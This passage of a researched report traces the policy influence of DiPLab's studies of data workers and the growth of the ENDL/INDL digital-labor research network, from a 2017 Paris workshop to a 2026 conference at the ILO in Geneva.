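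On 22 February 2024 EnCOre brought a panel of micro-workers to a forum at the Parliament on alternatives to "uberization". According to Miceli and colleagues, the unions and campaigners there took up the micro-workers' demands in their later publications. Groups of data workers and content moderators also signed the forum's joint appeal. This is the project's best-documented effect, though it influenced a campaign rather than the law.

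The EU's Platform Work Directive legally presumes that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. After labor ministers approved it on 11 March 2024, DiPLab wrote in *DiPLab Joins in Celebration as EU Passes Platform Work Directive* (2024) that the team had played a "significant role" by advising policymakers, unions and organizers. Casilli (2024), in *AI Workers Go To Brussels*, later called the February forum "a key turning point" in the directive's adoption, and Télécom Paris' *(Un)Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes almost the same claim.

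The dates make this doubtful. By DiPLab's own account, negotiations on the directive ended on 8 February, two weeks before the forum. The forum might have helped to win votes, but the deciding votes were Greece's and Estonia's. Wray (2024) explains in *Is the Platform Work Directive a win for workers?* that the two countries broke with France and Germany, which could then no longer block the directive. WeMove Europe's *Uber defeated by workers* credits the European Trade Union Confederation with persuading both governments. WeMove campaigned for the directive and is not neutral either, but its account is more specific. DiPLab may have influenced the text earlier through its advice, though it names no provision that it changed.

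*The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026) gives December 2026 as the deadline for member states to introduce the presumption of employment. DiPLab's research suggests that the presumption will solve only part of the problem. Many data workers in Madagascar have employment contracts and still complain of low pay, and Tubaro and colleagues consider policies based only on reclassifying workers to be one-sided.

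A second event at the Parliament, on 21 November 2024, focused on data workers. Casilli organized it with Milagros Miceli, a researcher at DAIR, and Leïla Chaibi, a member of the Parliament from The Left. The announced delegation came from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States. Casilli presented it as the first such delegation received by a European institution, though EnCOre's panel had already spoken at the Parliament in February. The event put data workers in front of policymakers, but no change in the law has been traced to it.

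The claims for HUSH are similar. In the project summary on the ANR website, which he wrote as coordinator, Casilli credits HUSH with influencing regulation through company audits and hearings with French and European decision-makers. He names no rule that changed.

### Evidence to a Spanish committee

On 23 May 2025 Casilli gave evidence to the Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, which Spain's labor ministry had set up. According to the committee's *Hearing Report* (2025), he described data work as a stage that comes before the algorithmic management of workers and that policymakers often overlook. He also reported that some data workers in Madagascar received sugar, rice and beans instead of money.

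Casilli recommended pressure on companies to meet ethical standards, support for workers' own organizing and lawsuits, and platforms owned by workers or communities. He thought none of these would be enough alone. He also pointed to the EU's due diligence directive, which aims to make large companies legally accountable for their supply chains, and suggested that Spain could lead in applying it. The hearing report records this advice but no resulting decision.

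## From a Paris workshop to an international network: ENDL and INDL

Casilli and Tubaro also helped to build a network for others who studied digital labor. It began with a workshop in Paris on 21 February 2017, more than a year before DiPLab posted its first questionnaire. Casilli's department at Télécom ParisTech, as his school was then called, convened the meeting. *Birth of ENDL, the European Network on Digital Labour* (Graham, 2017) lists 18 participants, including sociologists, economists, geographers and media scholars. Sixteen attended in person. Carlo Vercellone took part remotely, as did Tiziana Terranova, whose essay on free labor had helped to start the debate 17 years earlier.

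Several of the others, including Sébastien Broca, Karen Gregory and Mark Graham, had already spoken at Casilli's seminar.

The participants wanted to make the field more visible through meetings, projects and joint publications. They also wanted to clarify its vocabulary, since researchers were using "digital labour", "virtual work", "consumer work" and "free labour" with overlapping meanings. They set up a shared bibliography, a document for drafting a glossary, a map of research areas and a mailing list that anyone interested could join.

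Casilli (2023) recalls setting up the network "with a few friends", and Jen Schradie, who attended the workshop, is also a co-founder. The group planned a second workshop in Edinburgh for autumn 2017, but it probably never took place, since the network's own short history, in INDL's *CfP* (2022), goes straight from the Paris workshop to 2019.

### A new name and a grant

Casilli says ENDL became INDL about two years after its launch. In an email inviting members to a conference in June 2019, Casilli (2019) joked that INDL was "the branch of ENDL bent on world domination". For a while people used both names. *Presentation at the European Network on Digital Labour Meeting in Paris* (Newlands, 2019) describes Gemma Newlands, who spoke at that conference, as a new member of ENDL. Casilli's call for students to present in Milan in 2020 also used the old name.

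The June 2019 conference was INDL-1, so the numbering leaves out the founding workshop. The first day was about policy, and DiPLab presented its French results. According to the program from ENS Paris-Saclay (2019), three micro-workers shared a panel with Joseph Dureau of the company Snips and Daniel Benoualid of Foule Factory, the platform DiPLab had surveyed. The second day was for researchers. Six doctoral students presented their work, with Schradie and Broca as discussants.

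Julian Posada, then at the University of Toronto, was one of the chairs that day. He also handled applications for the next meeting, a graduate colloquium in Toronto in October. *CfP* (Posada Gutierrez, 2019) warned applicants that the network could not pay for their travel or accommodation.

The Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF) gave Casilli and Tubaro a small-group grant for 2020–21. *Consolidating the International Network on Digital Labour (C-INDL)* describes the network as "informal, yet vibrant". Casilli and Tubaro planned two workshops, one in Milan on AI and one in Edinburgh on the history of the gig economy. Each would include a colloquium organized by and for doctoral students. They also intended to invite union leaders, policymakers, journalists and educators, partly to help them negotiate with platforms.

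The pandemic delayed both workshops and moved them online. The Milan workshop took place in November 2020 instead of March. Casilli's program included six doctoral students, and Janine Berg of the ILO was the only speaker who was not an academic.

The Edinburgh event followed in October 2021 and dealt with how workers can obtain and use the data that platforms collect about them, rather than with the gig economy's history. University of Edinburgh's *Digital Worker Inquiry* (2021) lists as a partner the Scottish Trades Union Congress, whose general secretary, Roz Foyer, gave the closing keynote. Other speakers included James Farrar, a lead claimant in the case that won Uber drivers employment rights in the UK Supreme Court. The schedule in *Digital Worker Inquiry* (2021) has seven panels but no doctoral colloquium. Together, the two events largely delivered what the grant had promised, though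 unions played a much larger part than policymakers.

### From 18 researchers to an annual conference

The table lists the founding workshop and the nine numbered conferences. Some sizes are the organizers' figures and others are counts of program entries, so they don't all measure the same thing.

| No. | Date | Place | Theme | Main hosts or partners | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 21 February 2017 | Paris | Launch of ENDL | Télécom ParisTech | 18 participants |
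| 1 | 13–14 June 2019 | Paris | Micro-work platforms | France Stratégie, MSH Paris-Saclay | 27 speakers |
| 2 | 3 October 2019 | Toronto | Robots and labor | University of Toronto | One-day colloquium |
| 3 | 5–7 November 2020 | Online (Milan) | "Unboxing AI" | Fondazione Giangiacomo Feltrinelli | 16 speakers |
| 4 | 28–29 October 2021 | Online (Edinburgh) | Workers' use of data | University of Edinburgh, Scottish Trades Union Congress | 7 panels, 2 keynotes |
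| 5 | 3–5 November 2022 | Athens | Features and futures of digital labor | University of Athens, ILO, Greek unions' labor institute | More than 50 talks |
| 6 | 9–11 October 2023 | Berlin | Digital labor, with an emphasis on countries outside Europe | Weizenbaum Institute | More than 100 presentations |
| 7 | 28–30 October 2024 | Santiago | Digital labor and power dynamics | Organizing committee in Chile | More than 150 speakers |
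| 8 | 10–12 September 2025 | Bologna | Contesting digital labor | University of Bologna | 107 talks, plus keynotes and posters |
| 9 | 9–11 September 2026 | Geneva | AI supply chains | ILO, Yale, ACM SIGCAS | No figure available |

The conferences clearly grew through 2024. Athens was the first in-person meeting since the pandemic and the first with a large open program. It is harder to tell whether Bologna was bigger than Santiago. Before the Bologna conference, Casilli's *INDL-8 program now out!* (2025) announced close to 200 talks and posters. The program has 107 talks in its ordinary sessions, so either there were a great many posters or some speakers withdrew.

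The network was slow to hold conferences outside Europe. Of the nine numbered conferences, only those in Toronto and Santiago took place elsewhere. The range of speakers widened sooner. The Berlin conference included researchers studying taxi drivers in Mexico City, couriers in Rio de Janeiro and data annotators in South India. In his Santiago keynote, Casilli argued that scholars in richer countries often overlook South American contributions to the study of work and technology. He also looked forward to a Latin American chapter of INDL.

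A regional series for the Middle East and Africa had already begun in 2024. INDL's *Digital labor in the Middle East and Africa* (2025) announces the series' second conference, held online that November with the American University in Cairo and the University of Angers, where DiPLab's Myriam Raymond works.

The themes seem to have moved from platform work to AI, though not steadily. The 2019 conference was already about micro-work and AI training, and Milan was entirely about AI. The subject then broadened, and INDL's *Features & Futures of Digital Labor* (2022), the Athens program, has a session on AI alongside others on gender, cities, careers and regulation. By 2026 the focus had returned to AI. The call for papers for Geneva centered on AI supply chains, which include everyone and everything needed to make and run an AI system, from data workers to the companies that buy their work and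 the computing equipment. It listed platform cooperatives, the regulation of platforms, algorithmic management and gender as "legacy topics".

### Data workers in Bologna

The sociologists Federico Chicchi and Marco Marrone hosted the Bologna conference with Daniele Di Nunzio of the Fondazione Di Vittorio, an Italian union research institute. The theme was how workers resist digital technologies or use them for their own purposes. Judging by the titles in INDL's *Programme* (2025), about 20 of the 107 talks dealt with data work, micro-work or content moderation, and slightly more dealt with couriers and drivers. AI labor was a large subject at INDL a year before Geneva, but not yet the main one.

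Casilli had promised a day with data workers "inside a data center". It took place on 11 September at DAMA, a public technology center on the site of a former tobacco factory. The morning began with *In the Belly of AI*, a documentary Casilli had worked on, followed by a two-hour panel on new forms of unionism. Joan Kinyua spoke for Kenya's Data Labelers Association and Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, from Nigeria, for the international union federation UNI Global. The other panelists were a campaigner for Spanish couriers and a trade unionist from Bologna. In the afternoon, the program returned to research papers, on subjects such as data work in Nairobi, a moderators' strike at Stack Exchange and a drivers' cooperative.

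Workers' organizations also took part on the other days. Malgwi gave a paper on the mental health of African content moderators. Frida Mwangi of the Kenya Union of Gig Workers described how a Facebook group had grown into an organization that negotiates over policy. Ephantus Kanyugi of the Data Labelers Association co-wrote a paper on moderators in Kenya with Søren Bøgh Sørensen of Copenhagen Business School. Malgwi, Mwangi and Kanyugi contributed their own evidence and analysis, a larger role than describing their working conditions on a panel.

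The fullest account by a participant comes from Martijn Arets, a Dutch researcher on platform work. He was not one of the organizers, but he had already spoken at the network's Edinburgh event. In *From Bologna to Big Tech* (2025), Arets recalls meeting data workers whose jobs had changed them so much that people close to them no longer recognized them. Some had post-traumatic stress disorder and still had nightmares and trouble sleeping years after they stopped doing the work.

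Private customers order most taxi rides and meal deliveries, but the buyers of data work are nearly always companies. Arets concluded that campaigners can put pressure on these companies, as they have on clothing brands over conditions in their suppliers' factories. This is harder when a company buys finished software and doesn't know who prepared the data.

He was less impressed with established unions, which he thought were doing too little to give these workers useful tools. He cited Reversing.works, which works with platform workers to find out what data their apps store, use and sell, as an example of what was possible. He also complained that people in the debate stay in separate camps and take little interest in one another's views. His account is good evidence that the conference brought researchers into direct contact with data workers, but he does not report any agreement or campaign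 that began there.

### The ILO conference in Geneva

INDL-9 took place at the ILO's headquarters, three months after its member states had adopted the first international labor standards for platform work at a conference that ended on 12 June (ILO, *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention*, 2026). Uma Rani, a senior economist at the ILO, traces the convention back to legal research in about 2010 and to the ILO's surveys of platform workers, which began in 2015. In *If AI Had An Off Switch, Would You Use it?*, Rani presents this as a model for AI supply chains, where researchers would first gather evidence for policymakers to use later. The ILO's surveys began before ENDL existed, and Rani does not credit INDL with the convention.

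The call for papers focused more on business than Bologna's. INDL invited work on audits of suppliers, responsible purchasing and the "return on investment" of ethical AI, as well as on working conditions and collective bargaining. The choice of host may partly explain this, since governments, employers and unions run the ILO jointly, and a conference there had good reason to address companies too. The other partners were DiPLab, Yale University and ACM SIGCAS, a computing society's group on technology and society.

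eTrade for all's *9th Annual Conference of the International Network on Digital Labour (INDL-9)* (2026) lists three plenary sessions before the closing discussion, all about labor behind AI. They covered data work in Latin America, human labor and AI in China, and the details of data work within the supply chain.

Rani's reflection is the main published account of the closing round table. Alex Taylor of the University of Edinburgh asked the audience whether they would turn AI off if there were a switch. Only about a third raised their hands, though the conference was largely about the harm AI does to workers. Taylor argued that AI absorbs money that might do more good in health care, decent jobs and local infrastructure.

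Tubaro said the work is changing. To train large language models, companies pay people to write prompts and rank a model's answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This takes different skills from outlining objects in photographs, and Tubaro wanted researchers to document it. The change matters for DiPLab's findings because much of its early evidence concerns shorter and simpler tasks. Tim Newman of TechEquity, an American organization, suggested making a business case for labor rights.

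The organizers hoped to produce a roadmap for the next decade of research. Rani's article, published on 15 October, sets out questions for researchers and policymakers, but nobody seems to have published the roadmap itself. So far, no company or government appears to have changed its practice because of the conference.

### Ties among the members

Casilli described the Santiago conference as "a community coming together". People coming back, working together and taking over some of the organizing would be better evidence of this than large attendance, which is not enough on its own because academics often go to a conference once to present a paper and never return.

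At least nine of the 18 people at the founding workshop took part in a later INDL event. Gregory, for example, opened the Edinburgh meeting, and Kylie Jarrett gave a keynote in Berlin. At least 14 people who spoke in Athens in 2022 had a role in Bologna three years later, as speakers, chairs or organizers. One of them, Aishik Saha, was at Jadavpur University in India when he spoke in Athens, but by 2025 he was at the University of Athens, which had hosted the earlier conference. Most of the Athens speakers did not return, however, so the network has a stable core and a much larger group of occasional participants.

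Milagros Miceli is a clear example of someone whose role grew. She served on the scientific committee for Athens, hosted the Berlin conference with her colleagues at the Weizenbaum Institute, and represented INDL at the opening in Santiago. During the same period, she worked with DiPLab on EnCOre, the project that brought micro-workers to the European Parliament.

In Santiago she also presented the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Her fellow presenters were Camilla Salim Wagner, Adio Dinika, Krystal Kauffman of DAIR and Turkopticon, and the workers Alexis Chavez and Oskarina Fuentes (INDL, 2024). The inquiry gives workers more control than a survey like DiPLab's because they can decide which questions matter. INDL gave the project a plenary audience, but Miceli and her colleagues developed it through their own institutions in Berlin and at DAIR.

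Chicchi and Marrone followed a similar path. They edited a journal issue with Casilli, presented a paper together in Athens, and then hosted the conference in Bologna. Posada, who has also written with Casilli, chaired doctoral students in 2019, then served on the Athens scientific committee and took part in the closing session in Bologna. Posada is now at Yale, which is probably why the university became a partner in Geneva.

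These careers show that INDL helped people keep working together and gave younger researchers responsibility. They also show how much the network depends on Casilli, Tubaro and DiPLab. Both Miceli and Posada had other ties to Casilli's group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conferences from what those collaborations would have produced anyway.

Other centers developed independently of INDL. Fairwork, which Graham leads at Oxford, scores platforms on how they treat their workers. In *Action Research in the Digital Economy*, presented in Santiago, Graham (2024) argued that platforms can hide exploitation because workers and customers don't know how the platforms allocate work or calculate pay. Published scores give the public some of that information and companies something specific to improve. INDL has no comparable instrument, and its main product is its conference. The two are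 still connected, since Graham helped launch ENDL and Fairwork also presented its work in Berlin.

DigiLabour, a research lab that Rafael Grohmann founded in Brazil, seems to have been less involved in the network. Neither Grohmann nor the lab appears in the Bologna program, although researchers from Brazilian institutions gave seven talks there.
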